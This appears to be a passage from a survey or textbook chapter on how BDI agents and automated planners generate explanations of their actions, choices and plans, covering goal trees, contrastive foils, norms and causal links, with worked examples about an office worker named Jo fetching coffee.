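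The usual reply is that people think this way whatever the machine tells them. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior*, collected more than 1,300 explanations of what cars did in 14 driving scenarios. People saw as much purpose in the explanations when the car drove itself as when a person drove it. Users would probably attribute purposes to an agent even if it never mentioned any. But this is better evidence that the vocabulary comes naturally than that it is harmless. A car that explains itself in terms of purposes might strengthen any false beliefs that come with this way of thinking.

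A better reply, which applies only to some machines, is that words like "believed" can refer to something specific. When a BDI robot reports that it believed the dishwasher door was closed, the word refers to an entry that a developer can look up, so the report is true or false whether or not the robot was aware of anything.

The wording of an explanation can also make the agent's mind less prominent. Malle and colleagues distinguish reasons with a mental verb from reasons without one. "She went to the café because she thinks they have the best cappuccino" and "because they have the best cappuccino" give the same reason. A robot could also explain that it drove to the dishwasher "to open the door", without "I wanted". Leaving out "I believed" is riskier, since "because the door was closed" asserts a fact about the door, and the robot's camera may have been wrong. A designer who worries about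 giving the wrong impression could drop the verb for goals but keep an equivalent for beliefs, such as "according to my camera".

### Climbing the tree and leaving out what the listener knows

Harbers and colleagues represent their firefighter as a tree whose top goal, handling the incident, divides into extinguishing the fire and saving the victim. He can extinguish the fire with water or foam. The agent decides what to do by working down the tree. The explainer starts at the action and works up, collecting the goals and beliefs behind each decision.

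If someone asks the firefighter why he is using foam, the climb produces this list:

- There is no water available.
- He wants to extinguish the fire.
- He believes there is a fire.
- He wants to handle incidents.

The explainer then removes whatever the listener presumably knows. Everyone involved knows that firefighters handle incidents, and anyone at the scene can see the fire. That leaves "I use foam because there is no water available", which is probably what a human firefighter would answer.

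The weak point is "presumably", because what to leave out depends on who is asking. A commander on the radio, for example, may not know that there is a fire. The firefighter's explainer has no model of the commander, so whoever writes the filter has to guess in advance what to leave out.

Harbers and colleagues use a second rule for actions that could serve more than one goal. Going to the house is a step in both the plan for using water and the plan for saving the victim, so citing the nearest goal may leave the listener confused about which plan is under way. The explainer moves up the goal tree from both plans to the first goal they share, here handling the incident, and reports why the agent chose one plan over the other. In this case, it reports that there is a victim and that saving victims has priority over extinguishing fires.

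### Three rules for a short answer

Broekens, Harbers and colleagues (2010), in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, asked whether a single simple rule could do this work. They compared three ways of explaining an action: by the nearest goal above it in the tree, by the belief that enabled it, or by the next goal or action. Their agent cooked pancakes, but the rules are easy to apply to Jo's search for coffee:

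| Action | Nearest goal | Enabling belief | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the shop | to get coffee from the shop | I had money | to pay |
| Get a pod | to get coffee from Ann's office | Ann was in her office | to get coffee from her machine |
| Get his own staff card | to get a staff card | I had a card of my own | to go to the kitchen |

All three answers are reasonable for the pod. For the staff card, the nearest goal adds almost nothing to a description of the action. A step in a plan is often not done for the sake of the next one, and here giving the next step as the reason is misleading, because Jo can walk into the kitchen without a card and needs it only for the machine.

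Broekens and colleagues expected the best rule to depend on how an action related to its siblings in the tree, that is, whether the agent had to do all of them, do them in order or choose one. The best rule did vary between actions, though not in the way they had predicted, and every action seemed to need at least one element besides its parent goal. With 30 participants and one small domain, they offered their conclusions as hypotheses:

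- The parent goal is the best default, so programmers should give it a meaningful name.
- For a step in a sequence, the explainer should add the condition that enabled it.
- For an action that starts a new phase, it should give the parent goal and the condition that enabled that goal.
- A choice needs either a meaningful subgoal or more elements in the explanation.

Under these guidelines, Jo would explain his walk by saying that he wanted coffee from the shop and had money. This explanation is better than either reason alone, but it omits Ann and the kitchen, so someone who knows that there is free coffee down the corridor would learn little from it.

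### Collecting every reason

In 2021, Winikoff and colleagues presented a function that collects every factor that contributed to an action. A later step can shorten the list. Winikoff contrasts this general algorithm with the fixed patterns that Harbers and colleagues used to extract reasons.

The function takes an action A, a goal-plan tree and a trace. If A is not in the trace, it returns a special value meaning that the question makes no sense, and the agent can answer "I didn't". Otherwise it collects the following factors:

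1. The preconditions of A and of earlier actions, without which the agent could not have reached A.
2. The condition of each option the agent chose on the way to A.
3. The conditions that failed for other options at the same choice points.
4. A preference for the chosen option over each option that was open but not chosen.
5. The goals above A in the tree, except those that offer a choice. "I wanted to get coffee from the shop" already implies "I wanted to get coffee", so the explainer omits the vaguer goal.
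6. Links from A to later steps that depend on it.
7. Options that the agent had already tried without success.

The conditions and preferences in items 2 to 4 do most to explain a choice. Suppose the options have conditions C₁ … Cₙ and annotations V₁ … Vₙ, which record things like quality and cost. If the agent chose option i and had not tried any option before, the function returns

{Cᵢ} ∪ {¬Cⱼ : j ≠ i and Cⱼ was false} ∪ {Vⱼ < Vᵢ : j ≠ i and Cⱼ was true}.

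Every rejected option therefore contributes exactly one factor, because it was either unavailable or less attractive.

A link connects an action to a later one if the later action can happen only after the earlier one and needs its effect. The effect must be necessary for the later action but need not be sufficient. For example, Ann's machine requires Jo to have a pod and to be in her office, so getting a pod meets only part of its precondition. The function therefore checks whether the effects of the earlier action are among the preconditions of the later one, post(A₁) ⊆ pre(A₂), and ignores actions without recorded effects. It would link the staff card to the kitchen machine and not to the walk to the kitchen, which avoids the mistake in the table above.

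The method is fast enough for practical use. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree. Even an earlier, unoptimised version took less than a tenth of a second on trees of under 1,000 nodes, and the goal tree of one real application had 57 nodes.

### Why Jo went to the shop

Suppose that Ann is out, Jo has money, and a staff card is available. He sets off for the shop, and someone asks why. The explainer goes through the tree as follows:

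| Where it looks | What it finds | Explanatory factor |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Jo chose it, and its condition held | belief: I had money |
| Ann's office | its condition failed | belief: Ann was not in her office |
| Kitchen | its condition held, but Jo did not choose it | valuing: kitchen < shop |
| Goals above the action | "get shop coffee" is a sequence, "get coffee" a choice | desire: get shop coffee |
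| Later steps | getting coffee at the shop requires being there | link: go to the shop → get coffee there |

The tree contains no precondition for walking to the shop, and Jo has not failed at anything yet, so the list has five factors. If Ann had been in her office and Jo had still chosen the shop, the list would include a preference for the shop over Ann's office instead of Ann's absence.

A listener who hears "I preferred the shop to the kitchen" may ask what was better about the shop. A separate algorithm uses the annotations to supply the reason when it turns the factors into English. If quality is the most important attribute, the agent can answer that the shop has the best coffee. If Jo had chosen the kitchen even though quality mattered most to him, the agent could explain that he did so despite the poorer coffee, because the kitchen was cheaper and closer.

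This step can also make the choice look better than it is. Winikoff and colleagues give an example in which quality and price matter equally to Jo, who starts close to the shop. The generated sentence includes the shop's advantages in quality and distance but omits price, which matters more to Jo than distance and on which the shop is the worst option.

Now suppose that Jo goes to the shop only because Ann had left her office before he could get a pod. The explainer records the office plan as a failed attempt, leaves it out of the ordinary search for reasons, and compares the shop only with options Jo has not yet tried. The kitchen is close to Ann's office and the shop is far away, so distance now counts against the shop, but Jo cares more about quality and still prefers the shop. The answer is that Jo had money, prefers good coffee to bad, and tried but failed to get pod coffee.

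The two answers correctly distinguish two trips that end at the same counter, but the second leaves out why the attempt failed. The missing condition, that Ann had to be in her office when Jo wanted the pod, belongs to the plan that the explainer set aside. Langley and colleagues wanted an agent to explain how events departed from its plan. This answer shows only that they did, so the listener has to ask again.

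### Too many reasons, and reasons the agent never had

The list grows with every choice point. In another example from Winikoff, the agent gets its own staff card and then goes to the kitchen for coffee. Ann is out again, the agent has money, and it could have borrowed a colleague's card. If someone asks why it got its own card, the function returns six factors:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had a card of its own.
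- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred the kitchen to the shop.

A listener who was only curious about whose card it was would need two of them. An explainer can shorten an explanation somewhat without knowing anything about the listener. Winikoff's 2026 version removes preconditions that an earlier step was bound to bring about. For example, an agent explaining why it got coffee at the shop need not mention that it was at the shop, since it had just gone there. This version also omits links, which survey participants had not favoured. To shorten the explanation further, the explainer needs to know more about the question, such as which alternative the listener had in mind.

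Some of these factors are not quite reasons in Malle's sense. Winikoff observes that preconditions and the conditions of chosen options relate to why the agent was able to act, whereas failed conditions and preferences relate to why it chose to. Malle would call a factor that only made an action possible an enabling factor. For example, "I had money" is a reason if the agent checked for money when it selected the plan. If the program never tested that belief, and the payment would have failed without money, "I had money" explains only how the trip succeeded.

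A more serious problem is that the function can report preferences the agent doesn't have. When an agent has a free choice between several available options, the function infers that it preferred the one it chose. That is correct if the agent compares its options, but some interpreters pick an applicable plan arbitrarily, and a preference reported for them would be an invented reason. Winikoff's function reports no preferences for agents that try their options in a fixed order, so the problem doesn't arise there. For free choices, the designer has to make sure that the preferences are real. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017), in *No Pizza for You*, proposed BDI agents that select plans based on values and can therefore explain a decision by the values that produced it.

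Such preferences can change with the agent's circumstances. An agent that values both good coffee and saving money may take the free coffee at the end of the month, when its salary has run out. An honest explanation must give the preference the agent had when it chose.

### When the goal changes halfway

These methods work best when an agent finishes what it starts. They have trouble explaining why the firefighter went to the house if he set out to extinguish a fire but ended up rescuing a victim.

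If the explainer uses the rule for ambiguous actions and looks up what he believes now, it will answer that there was a victim and that victims have priority. This is false, because he did not know about her when he set out. If it uses the goal he had at the time, it will give the true but misleading answer that he went to extinguish the fire. The next-step rule could give either answer, because he planned to put water on the fire next, but the next thing he did was carry her out.

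Winikoff and colleagues' function does no better here. If the two trips to the house have different names, it can report the goal of extinguishing the fire. If the preconditions are also written down, it can report a link between this trip and putting water on the fire. It reports no link to the rescue, because the rescue plan contains its own trip to the house and so does not depend on this one. It also cannot report a failed attempt, because the plan for the fire has only been interrupted.

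The time stamps that Winikoff and colleagues later added in *AgentSpeaX* would prevent the false answer by showing that, when he left, his goal was to extinguish the fire. But that explainer collects only factors up to the moment of the action, so it would leave out the victim he saw afterwards.

This is right by Malle's definition, because a reason is something the agent considered when deciding, and the firefighter did not consider the victim when he decided to go. But someone who asks this question while watching him carry her out probably also wants to know how the trip relates to the rescue. The fuller answer that Harbers and colleagues recommend therefore includes facts that were never reasons for going, such as his change of goal on arrival.

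Whether the programmer represents extinguishing the fire as a goal or as a plan affects how easily an explainer can give that answer. In 2APL, the agent language that Harbers and colleagues used, the interpreter tries to pursue every goal in every cycle. The firefighter cannot fight the fire and carry the victim at once, so the program must explicitly drop one goal when he takes up the other. This is more work for the programmer, but an explainer can always cite the current goals. A plan is easier to interrupt because its remaining steps can wait, but it is also easier to lose track of which plan an action belonged to.

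Harbers and colleagues handle the interruption with a rule that applies whatever the firefighter is doing. If he believes there is a victim, he saves the victim and then continues with his original plan. An explainer that logged each use of this rule could report the belief that made him stop fighting the fire and his intention to go back to it.

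## Explaining a choice between alternatives

An agent makes a choice when it takes one of several options at a decision point. In a goal-plan tree, the decision points are the goals for which the agent has to pick a single child. Jo reaches one when he decides where to get coffee, and another if he picks the kitchen and has to decide whose staff card to use. Getting his own card therefore depends on two choices, but someone who asks him about the card is probably curious about only one of them.

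### The alternative behind a question

People who ask why something happened usually expected something else. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton, who argued in 1990 that every "why" question contains an implicit "rather than". *Geração de explicações contrastivas para seleção de objetivos em agentes BDI* (Jasinski, 2022) gives the example of a barn that caught fire. Someone explaining the fire will mention a short circuit and flammable material nearby. They won't mention the oxygen in the air, although the barn could not have burned without it, because the listener is comparing this barn with barns that don't burn, which also contain oxygen.

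Researchers call a question of the form "why X rather than F?" contrastive, and they call F, the alternative the questioner had in mind, the foil. A different foil can change the answer. If Jo walks to the shop to buy coffee, one colleague may ask why he didn't go to Ann's office, and the answer is that Ann was out. Another may ask why he didn't get free coffee from the kitchen, and the answer is that the kitchen coffee is bad.

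The contrastive question "Why did you go to the shop rather than to Ann's office?" is about a trip that Jo made, while the hypothetical question "What would you have done if Ann had been in?" is about a situation that did not occur. An explainer can answer the first from the tree and a record of which conditions held. To answer the second, it has to work out how the program would behave with different beliefs, as Debrief did when it reran the pilot's decisions. Winikoff's 2026 method handles only contrastive questions. He leaves hypothetical ones to future work, including questions about what would have to change for the agent to act differently and which changes would make no difference.

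### Using the foil as a filter

The function in the previous section collects every factor behind an action X. Winikoff uses the foil F to remove the factors that don't help to explain why the agent did X and not F. The explainer finds both actions in the goal-plan tree and looks for their closest common ancestor, which is the lowest goal above both of them. The paths to X and F separate there. It then filters each kind of factor:

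- **Goals.** It drops every goal that lies above both X and F, because the agent would have had that goal either way.
- **Preconditions.** It keeps the preconditions of X and drops those of earlier actions.
- **Conditions that held.** It keeps the condition of X and of the options that lead only to X, and drops those that lead to both.
- **Failed conditions and preferences.** It keeps those from the closest common ancestor down, and drops those from choices higher up.

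Let anc(N) be the set of goals above N, and let c be the closest common ancestor of X and F. Goals and the conditions of options come from anc(X) \ anc(F), while failed conditions and preferences come from (anc(X) \ anc(F)) ∪ {c}. The second set includes c because c is where the agent decided between X and F.

Winikoff justifies the rule about preconditions with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, which include giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone who asks about X presumably saw the earlier actions and wasn't surprised by them, so X is the first action that needs explaining.

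In the earlier card example, the question "Why did you get your own card?" yielded six factors. If the listener adds "rather than a colleague's", the closest common ancestor is the goal of getting a staff card, and only two factors remain:

| Factor | Position in the tree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | a goal above both cards | dropped |
| A staff card was available | the condition of the kitchen option, above both cards | dropped |
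| Ann was not in her office | the choice of where to get coffee | dropped |
| It preferred the kitchen to the shop | the choice of where to get coffee | dropped |
| It had a card of its own | the condition of the action itself | kept |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | the choice of whose card to use | kept |

The filter works well here because the two actions are close together in the tree. It removes much less if the paths separate near the top. If someone asks Jo why he went to the shop rather than to Ann's office, the closest common ancestor is the goal of getting coffee, at the root. The answer correctly includes Ann's absence, but it also includes Jo's preference for the shop over the kitchen, which has nothing to do with the question. The filter keeps a factor for every option at the point where the paths separate, even though the listener asked about only one of them.

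Winikoff's account is somewhat stricter about what an answer includes when the agent tries its options in a fixed order. If Jo's program checked the kitchen first, then the office and then the shop, the answer about the office would leave out why the kitchen was unavailable. Winikoff's reason is that an option tried before the foil can't explain the difference between the foil and what the agent did. A similar restriction for free choices would make the answers shorter still.

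### When the listener doesn't name the foil

People often ask "why did you do X?" without stating the foil, so the explainer has to consider every foil they might have meant. Intuitively, a valid foil F is an action the agent could have done instead of X but did not. Checking this directly would require searching through the agent's possible runs. Winikoff instead uses a test on the tree, which requires that X and F both lie below a goal where the agent picks one option, and that each be a possible first action of its own option.

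Getting a colleague's card, walking to Ann's office and walking to the shop are all valid foils for getting one's own card. But walking to the shop is not a valid foil for walking to the kitchen, because the kitchen option starts with getting the card, and Jo had already chosen it over the shop when he did that. This may surprise a colleague who first notices Jo in the corridor and wonders why he isn't going to the shop. A helpful explainer would have to refer the colleague to the earlier decision.

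If the listener names no foil, the explainer combines the answers for all the valid ones:

E(X/?) = ⋃ E(X/f), for every valid foil f of X.

The method therefore drops a factor only if it is irrelevant to every valid foil. This cautious rule keeps what the listener wanted as long as their foil is on the list, but it can also undo the filtering. For example, the shop is a valid foil for getting one's own card, and the paths to them separate at the root, so the combined answer contains all six factors again. The method removes more factors when explaining actions late in a run, because it drops the preconditions of earlier actions whatever the foil is.

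A designer could instead have the explainer guess the most likely foil, but a wrong guess can remove the reason the listener wanted. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula and explains, "I did this because I have a spatula." The foil here is tossing the pancake in the air, so the explanation omits that the first side was done. A listener who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would have needed that fact. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

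### How much shorter the answers become

To measure how much shorter contrastive answers were, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees. Each had at least 20 nodes and at most five levels, with two to five children per goal. He based these settings on the pancake robot tree that Broekens and colleagues used. For every action in every tree, the program generated a run that included the action, then compared the length of the full answer with that of the contrastive answer for each valid foil.

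Once full answers had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive answer stopped growing, probably because a full answer gains factors with every earlier action and every level of the tree, whereas a contrastive answer covers only the part below where the paths separate. Contrastive answers were also substantially shorter on two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics.

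The saving may be smaller in real programs. Every action in the random trees had a precondition, and a full answer lists the preconditions of earlier actions while a contrastive one doesn't. Programmers of BDI agents seldom write preconditions down, so their agents' full answers would be shorter. The test also gave the explainer the foil each time, so it doesn't show how long the answers are when the listener leaves the foil out. Nor did it measure whether people prefer the shorter answers, which Winikoff tested with human participants.

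### Choosing which goal to pursue

So far the agent has had one goal and several ways to achieve it. An agent with several goals also has to decide which of them to pursue, and the owner of a cleaning robot may want to know why it is resting while the floor is dirty. Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues, in *Goal Reasoning and Explanations Generation in BDI-extended Agents*, point out that an ordinary BDI agent selects some of its desires as intentions but cannot describe how a desire became an intention. They use a more detailed model by Castelfranchi and Paglieri, in which a goal has to pass four stages:

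| Stage | What the agent considers | Status of a goal that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | beliefs that give it a reason to have the goal | active |
| Evaluation | beliefs that speak against pursuing the goal | pursuable |
| Deliberation | conflicts with other goals, and which it prefers | chosen |
| Checking | whether it has the means to achieve the goal | executive |

At each stage, Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues' agent constructs arguments for and against letting the goal pass. An argument consists of a conclusion and the beliefs and rules that support it. One argument attacks another by contradicting its conclusion or something it relies on. The agent then accepts a set of arguments that do not attack each other and that counter every attack from outside the set. It saves the arguments from each stage so it can later report why the goal passed.

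In an example from Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues, an agent considers whether to take a man with a broken arm to hospital or send him to a shelter. A broken bone suggests a severe injury, but a broken arm may not be serious enough. The agent then notices that the fracture is open, concludes that the injury is severe, and activates the goal of taking him to hospital. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues distinguish a partial explanation, which contains only accepted arguments, from a complete one, which also contains the arguments that lost. Here the partial explanation would mention the open fracture, and the complete one would add that the agent had considered whether a broken arm was serious enough. A listener who thinks that broken arms can wait needs the complete explanation, because only that one addresses the objection.

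*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) applies the same idea to actions. The agent explains an action by showing that nothing attacks the argument for it, or that other accepted arguments defeat every attacker. It can also explain why it rejected an action.

### Contrastive questions about goals

Jasinski added contrastive questions to the four-stage model. He took three kinds of contrast from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber. A user can ask why a goal has one status rather than another, why one goal got further than another, or why the same goal got further at one time than at another. He also combined the last two, so that a user can compare different goals at different times. The agent's log records every change in its beliefs and the status of its goals, so the explainer can reconstruct what the agent believed at the time.

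His example is a robot that sweeps up solid dirt and mops up liquid. It will not mop if its battery level is below 40, its storage is filled to 80 or more, or its mop is broken. It will not sweep if the battery is below 30 or the storage is filled to 90 or more. At one point the floor has liquid in one place and solid dirt in another, the battery is at 35, the storage is at 85 and the mop is broken. The robot sweeps, although it normally gives mopping priority.

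If the owner asks why the robot is not carrying out the goal of mopping, the explainer collects the conditions that can block this goal and keeps those that the robot believed:

reasons = blockers(mop) ∩ B, where B is the set of the robot's beliefs.

The explanation includes the low battery, the full storage and the broken mop, but also the liquid on the floor, which is the robot's reason for wanting to mop. The liquid appears because the programmer included it in the blocking rules so that they would not run when there was nothing to mop. Jasinski acknowledges that this makes the program more efficient but the explanation more confusing.

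A second step reduces the list to the smallest sets of conditions that account for the goals in the question. Here any one of the four conditions is enough, so "because the floor was wet" would formally count as an explanation. Even a sensible choice from the list could mislead the owner. If the robot mentions only the mop, she may replace it and find that the robot still won't mop, because the battery is low and the storage is full.

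The owner could also ask why the robot is sweeping but not mopping. For this question, the method keeps only the kinds of condition that matter to both goals. The robot can answer that it had enough charge, or enough storage left, to sweep but not to mop. The method leaves out the broken mop because sweeping doesn't require a mop. This is a poor result, since a person would probably mention the broken mop first. Jasinski notes the omission and adds that the robot would mention the mop in answer to the first question.

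The comparison over time works better. When the owner asks why the robot replaced its mop later rather than straight away, the robot can answer that no replacement was available at first. If two goals have no conditions in common, the explainer answers a simpler question instead. For example, when asked why it was resting rather than sweeping a certain spot, the robot can answer that it did not know of any dirt there.

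These explanations depend on how the programmer wrote the agent. Jasinski compares two versions of a cleaning program that behave the same way. In one, a belief about dirt creates the goal of cleaning, so an explainer can trace the goal back to the dirt. The other starts with the goal, so an explainer cannot recover the reason for it. If an agent selects goals at random, Jasinski has the programmer declare that it preferred whichever goals it selected, so its preferences can be invented.

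### When a rule decides

An agent may also reject an available, effective option because a rule forbids it. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, gives the example of a homeless man who begs for money. If someone asks why he doesn't mug people instead, he might answer that mugging is against the law.

Langley adds two abilities to explainable agency. An agent has normative agency if it follows its society's norms, including laws, customs and moral principles, as far as possible. It has justified agency if it also explains its activities in terms of those norms.

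When norms conflict, an agent has to justify breaking one of them. Langley describes a man who drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, runs red lights and drives on the pavement, though he takes care not to hit anyone. He explains afterwards that he thought his friend's life was in danger and that saving it mattered more than traffic laws.

Now suppose the friend was only late for a film. The driver could truthfully explain that he cared more about arriving on time than about traffic laws. A BDI agent could report the same thing as a valuing, and its explanation would be faithful. But it would not justify the drive, because being on time for a film is not a good enough reason to endanger people. To justify breaking a norm, an agent has to cite a reason that its listeners accept as outweighing that norm.

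Langley accepts only faithful explanations, so an agent may not make itself look better by citing a respectable norm that played no part in its decision.

Langley suggests that an agent with both explainable and normative agency would need nothing more to have justified agency. If the agent stores norms in the same form as its goals, its record of a decision will include the norms it weighed, and the explainer can report them like any other reason. Langley presents this as a hypothesis and names several ways it could fail, such as that norms may differ from goals in ways that require richer explanations. To test it, he proposes adding each ability to an agent separately, then combining them and checking whether the agent can give acceptable justifications, perhaps in a driving simulator.

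An agent can report a norm that it applied. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) describes an agent that observes a child smoking marijuana and concludes that it should alert the police, because one norm classes the behaviour as illegal and another requires the agent to report illegal behaviour. It is harder for the agent to defend that conclusion to parents who think it should have spoken to them first, because it must also represent the competing norm and why the duty to report took priority.

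### Showing which policies the alternative would break

Merhout and Inclezan built an explainer for agents that follow written policies. Their example is a program that schedules nurses. It can break a policy in exchange for penalty points, and it looks for the schedule with the lowest total penalty. Breaking a nurse's preference adds three points. Leaving a shift short of staff adds five points plus one for each missing nurse, so a night shift with one nurse instead of three adds seven.

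When a user asks about an assignment, the explainer proceeds in three steps:

1. It turns the foil into a constraint. If the question is why Zelda has Saturday 3 February off, the constraint forbids giving her that day off.
2. It runs the scheduler again with this constraint.
3. It reports the policies that the new schedule breaks.

The new schedule breaks the policy that Zelda's first weekly day off should be a Saturday, so the explainer gives that as the reason. This method answers a contrastive question by working out a hypothetical case, whereas Winikoff's method finds the difference between X and F in the record of what happened.

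The case of another nurse, Howard, who has no recorded preferences, shows the weakness of this approach. The user asks why he did not get the day shift on 8 February. With Howard forced into that shift, the scheduler cannot find the best schedule in a reasonable time, so the program stops it after five seconds and uses the latest schedule found. In that schedule, Yanni has to work the night shift although she prefers days. The explainer therefore answers that all possible schedules would violate policies, and cites Yanni's preference.

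The program has not shown this, because it stopped before ruling out a schedule that breaks no policy. Yanni's role is also arbitrary, since another schedule might have broken a different nurse's preference. The explainer does add a note that other schedules may violate different policies. In a survey of 12 people, five wanted more information about Howard's case and three wanted more about Zelda's, and one of them asked for all the reasons instead of the note.

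Even if the answer were complete, Howard might not accept it. He may need the day shift because he looks after a child, and he could reasonably ask why Yanni's preference should count for more. The explainer names the policy that the alternative would break, but omits the penalty and the programmers' reason for setting it at three points.

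## Explaining a plan

An agent can explain a single choice by reporting which conditions were true and what it preferred when it made the choice. For example, Jo chose the shop because Ann was out and he dislikes the kitchen coffee. To explain a plan, an agent has to show how the steps fit together, why they reach the goal, and why the plan is no worse than other plans. Jo's reasons for choosing the shop don't explain why he stopped at a cash machine first, or why he paid before collecting his coffee.

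A step in a plan can be needed because of conditions expected hours later. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes a planner (a program that works out a sequence of actions from a description of a problem) for an electricity network. Early in the afternoon, the planner reversed the current through a transformer to keep the supply within thermal limits during the evening peak, when the network would be too heavily loaded to reconfigure. An engineer who looked only at the afternoon's conditions would see no need for the change.

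### Six questions about a plan

Fox and colleagues list six questions that an explainable planner should be able to answer:

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | the later step that this one makes possible, or a comparison with what the questioner would have done |
| Why didn't you do something else? | a flaw in the plan that uses the alternative, or evidence that it is no better |
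| Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine? | a comparison of the two plans on that measure |
| Why can't you do that? | the condition that blocks the action, or a proof that no plan reaches the goal |
| Why do I need to replan at this point? | the fact that the rest of the plan relied on and that no longer holds |
| Why do I not need to replan at this point? | evidence that the plan still works despite the surprise, or that the event was expected |

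The meaning of the first question depends on the plan's length. In a long plan, the user may not see which later step an action supports, so naming that step is enough. In a short plan, the user can see this, so the question probably means "I would have done something else". Fox and colleagues warn against obvious answers such as "because it got me closer to the goal", which applies to any sensible step.

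### Explaining the algorithm, the model or the plan

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes explanations by what they cite. An algorithm-based explanation describes the planner's search. For Jo's trip, such an explanation might be that, of all the steps the search considered, walking to the shop had the lowest estimated distance to the goal. This helps a developer debug the search but means little to anyone else.

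A model-based explanation uses the planner's description of the domain, which covers what each action requires, changes and costs. For example, "You can't collect coffee at the shop until you have paid." This kind of explanation suits users and the people who wrote the model, and it remains valid whichever planner found the plan. An explainer can also describe features of the plan itself, such as its total cost or the places it passes through.

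A model-based explanation can show that a plan is good without showing how the planner found it. Two planners that search in different ways may produce the same plan, and the same explanation would fit both. Users usually want this kind of explanation, but it is faithful only to the reasons the plan is good, not to the search that produced it.

According to Chakraborti and colleagues, users need model-based explanations for two reasons. They may be unable to do as much calculation as the planner, which is the problem the methods below address. Or a plan may look wrong to them because their model of the situation differs from the planner's, which calls for a different kind of explanation.

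### What each step is for

The usual way to explain a step is by its causal links. Lindner and Olz, in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, write a link as (A, e, B). Action A brings about the fact e, the later action B needs e, and no action in between undoes it. A can also be the initial situation, and B can be the goal. To find the links in a finished plan, an explainer searches backwards from each step for the nearest earlier step that supplied each fact it needs. The function that Winikoff and colleagues defined for BDI agents collects similar links.

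Suppose Jo now plans from descriptions of single actions instead of choosing among three ready-made options. Ann is out, and Jo has no money on him. The costs below are invented, and each combines effort, money and taste into one number.

| Action | Needs | Supplies | Invented cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw cash | – | money | 2 |
| Go to the shop | – | being at the shop | 5 |
| Pay | being at the shop, money | a paid order | 4 (the price) |
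| Collect coffee | being at the shop, a paid order | coffee | 1 |
| Get a staff card | – | a card | 1 |
| Go to the kitchen | – | being in the kitchen | 1 |
| Make kitchen coffee | being in the kitchen, a card | coffee | 12 (10 of it for the taste) |
| Go to Ann's office | – | being at the office | 3 |
| Get a pod | being at the office, Ann being in | a pod | 1 |
| Make pod coffee | being at the office, a pod | coffee | 2 |

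Pod coffee would cost 6, but Jo can't get a pod while Ann is out. The cheapest plan that works is to withdraw cash, go to the shop, pay and collect the coffee, for a total of 12. If a colleague asks why Jo withdrew cash, the explainer can trace the cash to the payment, the payment to the coffee, and the coffee to the goal. A good answer is "I needed it to pay for my coffee."

The links also show which parts of the order matter. Jo has to withdraw cash before he pays, but the model doesn't require him to withdraw it before he walks to the shop, so an explainer that presented the whole order as necessary would be wrong.

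Lindner and Olz find that causal links can produce strange explanations. In one of their examples, a robot has to serve a coke and also keep one in the fridge, which has room for only one. It serves the coke and then refills the fridge. Serving the coke creates the empty space that refilling requires, so there is a causal link between the two steps. Putting this link into words in the usual way gives the explanation that the robot served the coke in order to refill the fridge.

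Serving the coke made the refill necessary. Lindner and Olz use "demander" for a fact that makes a later step necessary and "enabler" for one that only makes it possible. Causal links don't distinguish demanders from enablers.

Sometimes no causal link connects an action to the reason for it. Suppose a robot passes too close to someone and then apologises. Apologising has no precondition, since the robot can do it at any time, so no causal link connects the apology to the passing. Similarly, withdrawing cash doesn't require an empty wallet, so causal links can't provide the most natural explanation for Jo's trip to the cash machine, that he had no money on him.

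Explainers also shorten explanations by joining links, but the result can be absurd. You can say that someone switches on a coffee machine to get coffee, although pressing the brew button comes in between. But joining the links in the fridge example gives the explanation that the robot served the coke so that there would be a coke in the fridge. Finally, links can be ambiguous when two steps supply the same fact. If a robot has to serve a drink and brings both coffee and a glass of water, the links don't show which was meant to be the drink.

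Lindner and Olz use a counterfactual test to find demanders. A fact e is a demander of step A if, had e been false at that moment, some selection of the steps after A would have reached the goal without A. If Jo had had money, going to the shop, paying and collecting would have been enough, so his lack of money is a demander of the withdrawal and the explainer can report it. The test also handles the coke and the apology, but it doesn't solve the problems with joined links or with two steps that supply the same fact.

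Testing whether a fact is a demander takes more computation than finding causal links. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids a steep growth in computing time as plans get longer. For a three-step plan on a real robot, finding the links and putting them into words took 120 milliseconds. Lindner and Olz argue from examples and leave to later studies the question of how people would like such explanations timed and worded.

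An explainer can also prove its answers. Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, represent a plan as logical formulas and construct each explanation as a proof. Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation* uses their method to answer why the user has to carry out an action, or why one action has to come before another. A proof shows only that the answer follows from the model. If Jo's model wrongly lists the shop as cash-only, an explainer could still prove that he had to withdraw cash.

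### Forcing the alternative

Causal links show what a step contributes to a plan. To show that the plan is better than one without that step, an explainer also has to work out the other plan.

For *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) collected questions from 15 people who had seen plans for three scenarios. Of the 168 questions, 157 were "why" questions. The most common kind, with 75 questions, was about why the plan included a certain action at all, and another 35 questions were about why it used one action rather than another. Almost 90% of the questions fitted the form "why A rather than B?" and concerned a particular decision in the plan.

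Their method, model restriction, turns such a question into a new planning problem:

1. The explainer turns the foil into a constraint φ, for example that the plan must include a certain action.
2. It adds φ to the model Π. Any plan for the restricted model Π × φ is a plan for Π that also satisfies φ.
3. The same planner solves the restricted problem.
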